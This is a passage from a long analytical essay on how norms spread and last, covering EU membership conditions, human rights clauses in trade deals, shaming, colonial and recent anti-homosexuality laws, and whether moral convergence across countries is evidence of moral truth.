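Persuasion still influenced some of the content of the new laws. The prospect of membership gave governments the motive to pass them, but OSCE staff helped work out compromises and lobbied undecided politicians. EU membership is a much larger reward than most governments can offer, so smaller rewards would probably have less effect than Kelley's figures suggest. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right, persuasion would have had most of its effect earlier, when European governments were still deciding what minorities were entitled to.

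The politicians who passed these laws usually defended them as a condition of membership and rarely said they were right. None of the four countries had reversed the changes when Kelley wrote, but they were still joining the EU or had only just joined. Later events in the Baltic states are a better test of whether the changes lasted, and the results are mixed. Estonia in 2016 and Latvia in 2020 began giving citizenship automatically to most babies born to stateless residents, although they no longer had any membership to gain. But in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both passed laws to phase out teaching in Russian at state schools.

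### Trade agreements and the selection problem

Most countries cannot join the EU, but many of them want to trade with it. Hafner-Burton used data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002 to test whether ordinary trade agreements could also improve human rights. Some agreements have "hard" clauses, which let one party withdraw benefits if the other abuses its people, while others have "soft" clauses that only mention human rights. Soft clauses made no clear difference. States with hard clauses were somewhat less repressive, and a government at the second-worst level of the terror scale was 6 per cent more likely to improve the following year if it had accepted a hard clause.

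Hafner-Burton also describes cases where the threat clearly mattered. After Rwandan soldiers killed people while clearing a refugee camp in 1995, the European Community withheld aid under its trade agreement until the government agreed to prosecute those responsible.

Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, suspect that better-behaved governments were simply more willing to accept hard clauses. A government that expects to torture people has good reason to refuse a clause that would punish it for torture. They coded 249 agreements and nearly reproduced Hafner-Burton's result. They then matched countries that had hard clauses with countries that had none but were similar in trade, democracy and ratification of human rights treaties. In this matched sample of 2,754 yearly observations, hard clauses had no measurable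 effect.

Their result is a good reason to doubt that the clauses have much effect, but their explanation is less convincing. They say the EU's agreement with Egypt does not mention human rights, unlike its agreement with Chile, which has a hard clause. But Article 2 of the Egyptian agreement calls respect for human rights an "essential element", standard wording in EU agreements since 1995. Egypt's government may have accepted the clause because it did not expect the EU to enforce it. If many governments reason the same way, the clauses would have little effect even on those that intend to go on abusing people.

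Selection can also make pressure look weaker than it is. Suppose outsiders try to persuade 100 governments to release their political prisoners, and 40 agree. They then threaten sanctions against the other 60, and 18 give in. Persuasion seems to work 40 per cent of the time and pressure only 30 per cent, but persuasion had already failed with all 18 governments that gave in to pressure. Outsiders tend to save threats for the most stubborn governments, so simply comparing success rates is misleading.

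Kelley partly avoids this problem by following the same dispute for years and checking when the law changed. But whenever the European organisations set a membership condition, they also tried persuasion, so we cannot be sure the condition would have worked by itself.

The reason for a reward can also be unclear. In 1999 President Clinton announced that he intended to give Mauritania trade benefits, after its government set up a commission that dealt with slavery among other issues. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* notes that Mauritania had also recognised Israel and broken off relations with Iraq. Mauritania did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007.

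### When criticism provokes defiance

Criticising another government is easier than imposing trade sanctions, and governments do it freely. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that the effect of criticism depends on who is criticising whom. A rival usually has little leverage, and people suspect its motives, so a leader can win support at home by defying it. An ally has more leverage, and its criticism is easier to believe.

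In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments take turns examining one another's human rights records, and the government under review must say publicly whether it accepts each recommendation. Across more than 40,000 recommendations in the first two rounds, governments were gentler with their allies, but they were also more likely to accept a recommendation from an ally than a substantively identical one from another country. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, so these figures do not show that anyone's treatment improved.

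*Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), which uses data from the same reviews, finds that governments tend to criticise rivals on sensitive issues and allies on safer ones. Allies, the critics most likely to be listened to, are therefore often the least willing to raise the most serious abuses.

Sometimes criticism makes a government defend a practice more strongly. Keen (2025), reviewing *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, describes Terman's account of Iran, where officials responded to foreign condemnation of stoning by defending it as essential to the country's religious authenticity and independence. Terman makes a similar argument about Uganda's 2014 law against homosexuality. We cannot see what either government would have done without foreign criticism, and the critics may have spoken up because the government was already determined to go ahead.

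Terman's survey experiments avoid that problem because Terman chose at random who read the criticism. Americans in these surveys largely supported international criticism on human rights until the United States was the target. Reading criticism of their own country made them less willing to mobilise for human rights. This is good evidence that defiance is a common reaction and not peculiar to dictatorships, though the surveys did not measure government policy.

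Not criticising a government can also do harm. Keen, who studied Sudan's famine of the late 1980s, thinks foreign governments' reluctance to criticise Sudan was deeply damaging and that public exposure eventually helped end the famine. Sudan then turned away from its Western allies, who lost much of their influence there.

The mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Goodman and Jinks (2013), in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, argue that scholars have been too quick to assume that pressure, persuasion and acculturation reinforce each other. For example, officials who receive aid for respecting a right might start to treat their compliance as something they are selling, and would then have less reason to respect the right once the aid stopped.

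### The sponsors withdraw, 2025–2026

President Trump froze most American foreign aid in January 2025. By July his government had cancelled more than four-fifths of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency, and closed the agency. The government also stopped taking part in the UN Human Rights Council and did not attend the UN's Universal Periodic Review of its human rights record that November. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, including UN Women, the UN's agency for women's rights. Britain decided to cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence.

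If human rights norms depended on Western money and pressure, governments should be abandoning them now that this support is being withdrawn. But a further decline in respect for human rights would be weak evidence that the withdrawal had caused it, because respect for them was already declining. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, had recorded nineteen consecutive years of global decline by the end of 2024.

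The withdrawal has also made human rights practice harder to measure. The State Department's reports on human rights in 2024, published in August 2025, were much shorter than earlier ones and left out whole subjects. The report on El Salvador found no credible reports of significant abuses, although the government had arrested more than 80,000 people under emergency powers and held many of them without trial. Scores based on such reports could improve while conditions got worse, which is the reverse of the problem Fariss identified.

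Local groups have suffered more visibly. In *At a Breaking Point* (2025), UN Women surveyed 411 women's organisations in countries facing humanitarian crises. Ninety per cent said aid cuts had affected them, and 47 per cent expected to close within six months if funding did not recover. If Simmons is right, losing these groups matters more than losing American criticism, because a treaty does little without local people to use it. Terman's work suggests that American silence will matter most in allied countries, which were more likely to listen, and least in countries hostile to the United States.

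Some governments have withdrawn from international commitments. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, which they called a tool of neocolonialism. Others still defend the norms without American leadership. In October 2025 the Human Rights Council condemned the Taliban's treatment of women by consensus and set up a body to investigate abuses in Afghanistan. But less than two years without sponsors is a short time in which to judge whether the norms will last, since reversals can come later. In Tunis, for example, slave imports resumed seven years after abolition.

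The landmine ban, one of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples of a cascade, has suffered a clearer setback. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided in 2025 to leave the treaty. The loss of a sponsor cannot explain these withdrawals, because the United States had never joined. All five countries were stable democracies that had joined the treaty freely, and their governments said they were leaving because they might need landmines against Russia.

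## Laws against homosexuality: spread by empire, repealed unevenly

Britain also spread laws against sex between men across its empire while its navy was still chasing slave ships. England and Wales repealed their own ban in 1967. In 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, told Commonwealth leaders that she deeply regretted "the fact that such laws were introduced" and the harm they were still doing (HKU Bulletin, 2018). By then many former colonies were defending the laws as part of their own culture.

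### A clause from the Indian Penal Code

The politician and historian Thomas Macaulay led the commission that drafted a criminal code for India in 1837. The commission declined to give its reasons for punishing "unnatural" sex because it thought public discussion of the subject would harm morals. The colonial government enacted a revised code in 1860. Its Section 377 punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature with any man, woman or animal" with up to life in prison, regardless of consent.

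According to Han and O'Mahoney's *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality* (2014), officials copied the Indian code, and later Queensland's code of 1899, in colonies across Asia and Africa. A ready-made code was useful because many colonial magistrates were amateurs without legal resources. Human Rights Watch lists nearly 40 countries and territories that inherited a law against homosexuality from Britain. Outright International traces Ghana's law instead to a code that a British jurist wrote for Jamaica. That code was the basis for a St Lucian code of 1889, which was in turn the basis for the 1892 code of the Gold Coast (now Ghana).

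The colonised peoples had no say in these laws. According to Human Rights Watch, whose account Han and O'Mahoney follow, the British introduced the laws because they feared their soldiers and officials would turn to sodomy in the colonies, and because they wanted to make "native" custom more Christian.

France dropped the crime of sodomy from its penal code in 1791, and its armies and colonial officials carried that code abroad. Whether a colony acquired a ban therefore depended heavily on which European power conquered it. Such laws also had sources other than Britain. Our World in Data's *Same-sex sexual acts legal* (2026) notes that most countries have banned homosexual acts at some time.

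### How much difference British rule made

Han and O'Mahoney compared the laws of 185 countries in 2010. About 70 per cent of countries with a legal system of British origin had a law against homosexual conduct, compared with 24 per cent of the others. The gap grew when they controlled for wealth, inequality, religion, democracy and other factors. For a country average in those respects, their model predicts an almost 80 per cent chance of having such a law if its legal system is of British origin, and a 4 per cent chance if it is not.

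A narrower list of only overseas colonies gives a similar result. Of the 30 former British colonies on it, 27 still had such a law, while only three other former colonies did, two of them Portuguese and one Dutch. According to the article, former British colonies were also 22 times more likely than all other countries to have a ban. This must be an odds ratio, as roughly 90% of former British colonies had a ban, compared with roughly 30% of other countries.

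Britain is unlikely to have chosen its colonies for their hostility to homosexuality, so the inherited codes probably explain most of the difference. But the data cover only the laws themselves, and enforcement varies widely. In HKU's *Queen and Empire*, Han said that even in the strictest colonial days governors often chose not to enforce these laws.

Han and O'Mahoney found no good evidence for other scholars' claim that British rule "poisoned" societies against homosexuality, which would make repeal slower. Former British colonies took an average of 75 years after independence to repeal their laws, compared with 94 for Spanish colonies and 29 for French ones. Counted from 1945 instead, the averages were 48 years for British colonies and 47 for Spanish ones.

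The comparison from 1945 includes only countries that had repealed their laws by 2010, which is a serious weakness. If two of ten British colonies repealed their laws after 48 years and the other eight never did, while all ten Spanish colonies repealed theirs after 47, the averages would look just as close. Han and O'Mahoney acknowledge that more British colonies than colonies of any other power had yet to repeal their laws, but add that these countries had been independent for less time. We still don't know whether British rule made repeal slower.

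Some governments adopted bans they had not inherited from an empire. Algeria did so in 1966, Cameroon in 1972 and Mauritania in 1984, all after independence from France.

### An import becomes a tradition

Most new states kept their colonial criminal codes at independence, because replacing a whole code takes a lot of work and few politicians had any reason to start with the clause against homosexuality. Even a law that nobody enforces can affect what people think. Ryan Goodman studied South Africa's sodomy laws and found that religious leaders could point to the state's condemnation as proof of what the community believed.

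Churches founded by European missionaries taught the same view to several generations. When Western countries began to repeal their own laws in the 1960s and later criticised others for keeping theirs, tolerance looked like the foreign idea. On the political science site Good Authority, Han and O'Mahoney reject the claim that tolerance of homosexuality amounts to colonialism, and point to African societies that accepted same-sex relations before Europeans arrived.

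Uganda's history shows that it can be hard to say which attitudes are traditional. Ugandan Christians honour a group of young converts whom Mwanga, the king of Buganda, put to death in the 1880s. According to missionary accounts, some of them had refused to have sex with him. Historians disagree about how much these refusals contributed to the killings, but in the story the king's conduct is the old way and the refusal is the new Christian one. Examples like this don't show that African societies in general approved of homosexuality, and many probably did not.

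The belief is sincere now, whatever its origin. When Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries in 2019 whether society should accept homosexuality, 7 per cent of Nigerians and 14 per cent of Kenyans said yes. The colonial norm has thus lasted, and people privately believe in it, although Britain imposed it without giving anyone a chance to argue against it. As with the Mormons and polygamy, people came to believe what the authorities had taught for long enough.

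### Judges reconsider the clause

In India the courts decriminalised gay sex after a long dispute over the clause. The Delhi High Court ruled in 2009, in a case brought by an HIV charity, that Section 377 could not apply to consenting adults in private. Two Supreme Court judges reversed this in 2013, saying that the law affected only a "minuscule fraction" of the population and that any change was up to parliament. In 2017 nine judges of the same court held in another case that Indians have a constitutional right to privacy, and criticised the 2013 reasoning because a group's small size is no reason to deny its members their rights. The dancer Navtej Singh Johar and others had already challenged the clause again, and in September 2018 five judges ruled unanimously in their favour.

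Courts normally presume that a law is constitutional out of respect for the elected parliament that passed it. In one of the judges' four opinions, Justice Rohinton Nariman held that Section 377 deserved no such presumption, because a foreign legislature had enacted it long before the constitution existed.

That removed a defence of the clause but did not show that anything was wrong with it, and India had kept most of the 1860 code, so the judges also examined the clause's content. The constitution allows the law to treat people differently only if the distinction serves a legitimate purpose. The judges found that distinguishing "natural" from "unnatural" sex between consenting adults served no such purpose. They also held that the clause violated privacy and dignity and drove gay men away from HIV services.

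Several Christian groups defended the clause, arguing that repeal would damage the family and spread disease, and that the decision belonged to parliament. Chief Justice Dipak Misra answered that judges must apply "constitutional morality", the principles in the constitution, even when most people's moral views differ. The phrase carried weight in India because B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution, had used it.

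This is one of the clearest examples of reflection among these cases. The court heard both sides, published its reasons, and overturned its own recent decision without a threat from any foreign government. The judges did read foreign cases, and in Global Voices' *A push for constitutional reform in Trinidad & Tobago* (2025), the activist Jason Jones says these included his own victory in Trinidad five months earlier. The judges may also have wanted to be in step with respected courts elsewhere.

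It was also mostly judges who did the reflecting. Pew found that the share of Indians who thought society should accept homosexuality rose from 15 per cent in 2014 to 37 per cent in 2019, still a minority after the ruling. But the decision has lasted, and the criminal code that replaced the colonial one in 2024 has no equivalent of Section 377.

Repeal in Trinidad and Tobago depended more on a court abroad. Jason Jones, who had left the country in 1996 because of homophobic violence, challenged the ban and won in the High Court in 2018. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal agreed that the ban was unjustifiable, but a majority upheld it because the constitution protects old colonial laws from challenge, according to the Law Association of Trinidad and Tobago (2025). The final appeal went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. One issue was whether an act of 1986 had merely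 re-enacted a colonial law of 1925, and so shared its protection (JCPC, *Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones*, 2026). The committee struck down the ban on 10 November 2026.

The government, the country's evangelical council and its largest Hindu organisation had opposed Jones (ABC News' *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime* (2026)). A court in London removed a law that Britain had introduced, but Trinidad is independent and has chosen to keep the Privy Council as its final court. Britain came much closer to dominance in five of its remaining Caribbean territories, where it repealed the bans itself in 2001 after local politicians had refused to.

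### Aid, loans and Uganda's law

In 2011 the British prime minister, David Cameron, suggested that Britain might cut aid to governments that persecuted gay people. Dozens of African activist groups objected, including some that represented gay people. They warned that the public would blame sexual minorities for any lost aid, and that threats would reinforce the idea that homosexuality was a Western import.

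Uganda has since tested such threats twice. President Yoweri Museveni signed a law in February 2014 that allowed life sentences for gay sex. The World Bank postponed a $90 million health loan, and several European governments withheld or redirected aid. In August the Constitutional Court annulled the law because parliament had passed it without a quorum. Because the ruling came days before Museveni attended a summit in Washington, many people suspected that the pressure had worked, but the court cited only the lack of a quorum.

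In 2023 Uganda passed a harsher law that keeps life imprisonment and adds the death penalty for "aggravated homosexuality", a category that includes repeat offences. The World Bank stopped approving new public loans to Uganda that August, and the United States withdrew the country's trade preferences. Museveni accused the bank of using money to make Ugandans give up their faith and culture. The Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in 2024. The bank resumed lending in June 2025, with safeguards against discrimination in its own projects, although the law was still in force.

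Prosecutors have used the law against ordinary people. In February 2026, police arrested two women accused of kissing in public, and the evidence included their social media pictures. According to Erasing 76 Crimes' *Ugandans Wendy and Denise speak out after imprisonment for kissing* (2026), the women spent almost five months in prison and on bail before the authorities withdrew the charges.

The political scientists Francisco Nuñez-Mietz and Lucrecia García Iommi argue that foreign campaigning provoked Uganda's first law, because opponents saw gay rights spreading through international networks and legislated to "immunise" the country against them. This fits Terman's account that leaders gain support by defying foreign critics. But a Ugandan member of parliament had proposed a bill that included the death penalty in 2009, before donors made most of their threats. A few months before that,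 American evangelicals had held a conference in Kampala on the dangers of homosexuality. Foreign pressure may have made the bill more popular, but it does not explain where the idea came from, and some of the foreign influence favoured the bill.

Ghana's experience is a little more encouraging for those who favour conditions on lending. Its parliament passed an anti-LGBTQ bill in 2024 that the president never signed, then passed another on 29 May 2026. The new bill sets prison terms of up to three years for identifying as LGBTQ+ and up to five for promoting or funding related activities. The finance ministry warned that signing it could cost Ghana $3.8 billion in World Bank financing and endanger a $3 billion IMF programme, according to Africa Confidential's *Parliament’s anti-LGBTQ law risks $3.8bn in World Bank financing* (2026).

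President John Mahama had not signed the bill by early November, when the opposition urged him to sign it (The Rio Times' *Ghana Opposition Wants Anti-Gay Bill Signed* (2026)). The money has probably contributed to the delay, but it has changed few minds in parliament. The Speaker has admitted that haste left the bill flawed, and he wants members to fix it and then enact it (Stewart's *Haste left Ghana with flawed anti-LGBTQ+ bill, Speaker admits* (2026)).

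Larger rewards, such as European Union membership, have achieved more. Cyprus repealed its ban in 1998 and Romania in 2001, both under pressure from European institutions while seeking to join the Union. This matches Kelley's finding on minority laws. Russia repealed its ban in 1993, when it wanted to join the Council of Europe, and has not formally restored it even though it no longer seeks to please European governments. But the repeal did not bring lasting tolerance. Russia has since declared the "LGBT movement" an extremist organisation, and its police raid gay clubs.

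### Is world opinion converging?

The sociologist Markus Hadler and the political scientist Jonathan Symons argued in 2018 that the world was dividing on homosexuality. Some states were extending rights to gay people while others were adding restrictions, and public attitudes were moving apart in a similar way. An index of acceptance by Andrew Flores of the Williams Institute also suggests polarisation. The world average had risen since 1981, but acceptance had risen in only 56 of the 175 countries and territories covered.

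Pew's surveys give a more hopeful picture, partly because they cover fewer countries. Between 2002 and 2019, the share of people who said society should accept homosexuality rose from 33 to 54 per cent in South Africa and from 1 to 14 per cent in Kenya, but the gap between the two countries grew from 32 to 40 percentage points. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether the term refers to the direction of change or the distance between countries.

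In Russia, however, the same figure fell from 22 to 14 per cent over those years. If Kenya later follows South Africa, the present division will be temporary, but these surveys do not show that Kenya will do so.

### New bans and repeals

Sixty-five countries had laws against homosexuality on 18 November 2026, according to *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90* (Stewart, 2026). The number had fallen from more than 90 at the start of the century to 63 before it began to rise. *Pride Month* (2026), by ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI groups, also counted 65 UN member states with such laws in May, and described the increase in 2025 as the first in almost a decade. Niger has since introduced a ban and Trinidad no longer has one, so the total has not changed.

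| Date | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Mali | First ban |
| March 2025 | Trinidad and Tobago | Appeal court restores the ban |
| July 2025 | Saint Lucia | Court strikes down the ban |
| September 2025 | Burkina Faso | First ban |
| Early 2026 | Senegal | Harsher penalties |
| June 2026 | Niger | First ban |
| November 2026 | Trinidad and Tobago | Privy Council strikes down the ban |

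Botswana also removed the last of its colonial provisions from the statute book, more than six years after its courts had struck them down.

Niger's new law punishes homosexuality with five to ten years in prison, and the same penalty applies to anyone who officiates at, witnesses or organises a same-sex wedding (Associated Press, *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality*, 2026). Mali has begun to enforce its new law, and a court convicted two men in October 2026 in the first such case. Earlier that month, two other men suspected of being gay were murdered in the capital, according to Manoël-Florisse's *Mali* (2026).

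Religion explains part of the pattern. Stewart (2026), in *Muslim nations add anti-gay laws as Christian nations repeal them*, points out that Muslims are the majority in 36 of the 66 countries that had such laws in June, and in all three countries with new bans. But Uganda and Ghana are mostly Christian, and their parliaments have been just as keen on these laws.

Colonial inheritance explains the new bans much less well. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were French colonies, and none of them inherited a ban. Their military rulers have expelled French troops and present themselves as defenders of national sovereignty, so a law that Western governments dislike suits them politically. They seized power and made these laws without facing an election, so the bans are better evidence about the rulers than about what their people would decide after hearing both sides.

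## What the cases share, and whether agreement is evidence of moral truth

Britain spread both the ban on the slave trade and the ban on sex between men, and both norms outlasted its power. Brazilians now condemn slavery and most Kenyans condemn homosexuality, and we have no reason to doubt that both groups are sincere. If one process can establish two norms that many people would judge so differently, agreement among countries may be poor evidence that a norm is right.

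### The eight cases compared

The test of independent origin concerns where a norm began. The tests of timing and right of reply concern how it spread, and those of persistence and private belief concern why it lasted. The table has no column for the test of interests because that test mostly concerns the states that promoted a norm.

| Case | Origin | Spread | Could those asked refuse? | Retention |
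|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's own abolition | Quakers and enslaved people objected long before Parliament did | Petitions, elections and fear of revolt | Free Britons could; slaves could only resist | Lasted, and became sincere belief |
| The Atlantic slave trade | Mostly imported from Britain | Payments, treaties and warships | France and the United States could; Portugal and Brazil could not for long | Lapsed in Brazil in the 1830s, held after 1850 |
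| Abolition in Muslim societies | Old local doubts, but few calls for full abolition | Foreign pressure and decrees, alongside a debate among scholars | Scholars could; rulers and owners had less choice | Slow in Tunis and Mauritania; now mainstream teaching, with exceptions |
| Footbinding | Chinese critics, long before the missionary campaign | Shame before stronger countries, pledges and perhaps cheap cloth | Mostly yes | Never returned, though many women still thought binding helped a girl marry |
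| Utah, Germany, Japan and Afghanistan | Local supporters everywhere, but few in Utah | Federal law or military occupation | They could object but rarely prevail | Lasted, except in Afghanistan, where support for girls' schooling outlived the law |
| The Universal Declaration and decolonisation | Several regions, though some key drafters had studied in America | Debate and votes among states; later revolts and pressure from new states | States could; colonised peoples had no vote in 1948 | Even governments that break the norms often pretend to respect them |
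| Human rights after the treaties | International texts that local campaigners took up | Membership conditions much more than argument | Yes, if they gave up the reward | Mixed |
| Laws on homosexuality | Bans: often colonial codes. Repeal: local campaigners, courts and parliaments | Bans: colonial rule. Repeal: court cases, votes and rewards | Bans: no. Repeal: usually | Both have lasted in many places, and new bans have appeared |

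Reflection is easiest to find where a norm begins. Quakers, Chinese scholars and Japanese suffragists all had their own reasons for objecting to an established practice, and most of them failed to persuade others for decades. They often began to succeed only after the balance of power had shifted. China had lost wars by the time its reformers made progress against footbinding, and Japan was under occupation when women got the vote. Britain's own abolition is the main exception, because the outside pressure on Parliament came from rebellious slaves and not from a stronger state.

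The cases differ most in right of reply, meaning how far those receiving a norm could contest it, and most of the differences come from what they risked by refusing. Small states could amend the Universal Declaration because each had one vote and risked little by saying no. Brazil risked far more in 1850, when British warships were in its harbours. The Baltic governments that Kelley studied were in between, since they could keep their old minority laws but would have put EU membership at risk.

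Whether a norm lasted depended less on how it arrived than on who could sustain it. Britain pushed for both of Brazil's bans on the slave trade, but only the second worked, because by then Brazil's government was strong enough to enforce it. Japan had a state that could uphold women's rights after occupation ended, while Afghanistan lacked one.

A norm's persistence and people's private belief in it are therefore weaker evidence of reflection than they may seem, since even colonial sodomy laws persist in much of Africa and have private support there.

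### Two arguments from history

Moral antirealists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, or that we could know them. They often argue that if people could discover such truths, it would be odd for reasonable and well-informed people to disagree about them forever.

The philosopher Michael Smith replied in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that such disagreements tend to end. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, sets out the argument in order to criticise it. It has three steps:

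1. People once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as stubbornly as they now disagree about other questions, and moral argument helped to bring them together.
2. Today's disagreements would therefore probably end too, if everyone were fully rational and well informed.
3. The best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths, which are far from obvious but which reasoning can reach.

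Michael Huemer, another philosopher, made a bolder argument in 2016. He claims that history supports one particular moral outlook, which he calls liberalism. He means something broader than a political programme: treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals, and opposing needless violence and coercion. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

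1. Societies have been converging on liberal values and practices across many separate issues.
2. If people can come to know moral truths, we should expect convergence.
3. If there are no such truths, we should expect values to diverge.
4. Either people became more liberal on each issue for cultural reasons that had nothing to do with truth, or they did so because liberalism is true.
5. Truth explains the convergence better, so liberalism is true.

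Much of the argument's force comes from an apparent coincidence. A historian can explain the end of the Brazilian slave trade by the British navy, the end of footbinding by national shame or cheap cloth, and women's suffrage by the efforts of suffragists. But Huemer asks why so many unrelated causes all pushed in the same direction, on war, torture, slavery, democracy and the rights of women, within a few centuries. Biological evolution is much too slow to explain changes like the abolition of segregation laws in the United States in the 1960s, which nobody attributes to racists having had fewer children.

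Huemer's own answer is that a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their contemporaries. They see some of their society's moral errors, though rarely all of them, and they tend to be influential. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. Later reformers built on his position. Over centuries, many small corrections could add up to a large change in a society's morals, even if most people simply believed what they were taught.

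### Are national values converging?

Surveys can check Huemer's first premise for recent decades. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the World Values Survey, which has asked people many of the same questions since 1981. They analysed 40 questions that appeared in every round of the survey, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how much the averages varied between countries.

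Countries had moved apart on 27 of the 40 values. They diverged most on whether homosexuality can be justified, where the spread grew by 141 per cent between the first wave and the last. They also diverged on divorce, abortion, euthanasia and whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

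Countries' views can also grow further apart while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies, also reports a shared trend and lasting differences. The economist Robin Hanson had already raised this objection to Huemer in *Testing Moral Progress*, writing that "what we've seen is change, not convergence".

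A realist could answer that values should diverge for a while if some societies discover a truth before others. Suppose ten countries all score 0 on some value and then, one at a time, switch to 1. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0.3 after one country has switched, 0.5 after five and 0.3 again after nine. On this view, the divergence is a temporary stage of convergence.

The survey data do not rule this out. Most of the divergence happened in the earlier waves, and in a fixed group of 33 countries Jackson and Medvedev found no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s. But the data so far would look the same if the division were lasting. They also found that neighbouring countries were becoming more alike, and that geographical closeness predicted shared values more strongly in the latest wave than in the first. This is easier to explain if regions are settling on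 different values than if everyone is slowly approaching the same ones.

The survey covers four decades and 40 questions, and different questions might give a different result. The values that diverged most concern sex, family and death, so the data do not undermine the agreement that the law should not recognise ownership of people. But they weaken Huemer's argument, because the supposed coincidence it relies on is striking only if many issues are moving together.

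In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer attacks the same premise from the opposite side. He argues that people in all societies have always shared their most basic values, so they had no original disagreement to converge from. This may be true of general values such as fairness or helping one's family. But the dispute over slavery was largely about who was entitled to fair treatment, and views on that have changed enormously since 1750. Sauer's stronger objection is that people have always been able to reason, and some argued against bias in ancient times, so Huemer needs to explain why the liberal changes came so late.

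### Why copied verdicts count for less

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, answers the challenge about coincidence by denying that the changes were independent. Campaigners borrowed from each other, as when American movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights. Societies also influenced each other by example, negotiation and force. For instance, most countries endorsed a Universal Declaration that their representatives had negotiated at the UN, rather than arriving at it separately.

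To see how much this matters, suppose that ten societies consider whether a practice is wrong. Suppose also that a society judging for itself has a 60 per cent chance of condemning the practice if it is wrong, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. Each independent condemnation is then three times as likely if the practice is wrong, so an observer who starts at odds of one to one can multiply the odds by three each time.

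| How all ten came to condemn the practice | Odds that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| All ten judged for themselves | 59,049 to 1 |
| Three judged for themselves and seven copied | 27 to 1 |
| One judged for itself and nine copied | 3 to 1 |
| One judged for itself and nine followed, but could have refused | about 115 to 1 |

Ten independent verdicts, each multiplying the odds by 3, give odds of about 59,000 to one. A society that automatically copies others would have condemned the practice whether or not it was wrong, so its agreement doesn't change the odds.

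The last row assumes that each follower accepts a correct verdict 90 per cent of the time and a mistaken one 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other followers. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the verdict is correct by 1.5, so nine acceptances raise them from 3 to about 115. Agreement is therefore better evidence when societies are free to refuse a norm, even if they did not think of it themselves. A government that signs under threat of blockade is closer to an automatic copy, so its agreement is weaker evidence.

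The historical record contains far fewer independent judgments against slavery than there are countries without it. Britain's decision influenced those of dozens of other countries through its treaties and colonies. The rebels of Saint-Domingue condemned slavery for their own reasons, as did the Druze in the eleventh century and the Moroccan scholar al-Nasiri in the nineteenth. These independent judgments are much stronger evidence that slavery is wrong than a few dozen more signatures on a treaty would be.

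Counting verdicts also causes trouble for the realist. In 1750 almost every society accepted slavery, and many had come to do so with little contact with each other. By the arithmetic in the table, that agreement would have been excellent evidence that slavery was acceptable. The realist can fairly reply that the people whose opinions counted were mostly free, and that many of them profited from slavery or hoped to. But then agreement is weak evidence until we know who took part in it and what they stood to gain.

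### Agreement without good reasons

Hassan mainly disputes Smith's claim that moral argument produced the agreement. People who change their minds during an argument may not do so because the argument is good. In an experiment in the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light in a dark room and asked how far it moved. Their estimates differed at first but converged when they had to state them in front of a group, without getting any closer to the truth.

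Hassan adds that many moral arguments have been between people on unequal terms. A colonised people may have to argue in the ruler's courts and schools, using the ruler's moral vocabulary. People can also come to agree with little argument. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and Scandinavian nobles had political and commercial reasons to become Christians. The converts' descendants grew up with the new norms and held them sincerely. The Mormons changed their minds about polygamy in much the same way.

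Hassan argues that science is different because scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree on what kind of evidence would settle it, while people who disagree about morality often do not. Scientists also win credit for overturning accepted views, whereas a person who rejects an accepted moral norm may lose friends or a job.

Hassan concludes that realists must show from the actual history that argument caused the agreement and that people accepted the argument for good reasons. He thinks Smith's inference fails if other explanations are even possible. Their mere possibility isn't enough, because an inference to the best explanation can survive rival explanations that are unlikely. In most of the eight cases, however, the rival explanations are likely, because pressure or prestige played a large part in spreading the norm. Good reasons are easiest to see among the people who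 first argued for the norm and in a few later debates, such as the one in India's Supreme Court.

### Wealth and self-interest

Copying explains why societies changed together but not why they changed in a liberal direction. If Nazi Germany had won the Second World War, other countries might have copied its values instead. Hopster accepts this and explains the direction by causes that many societies shared. They grew richer, traded more, and lived through the same world wars. Moral norms also help people cooperate, so societies with similar problems may settle on similar rules.

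Hopster's example is the abolition of slavery. He relies on Nigel Pleasants's argument about wage labour, which fits Parliament's 1833 decision poorly. Hopster also says people learned from the horrors of the Nazi regime. A realist can welcome this claim, since learning that racial persecution is terrible sounds a lot like discovering a moral truth.

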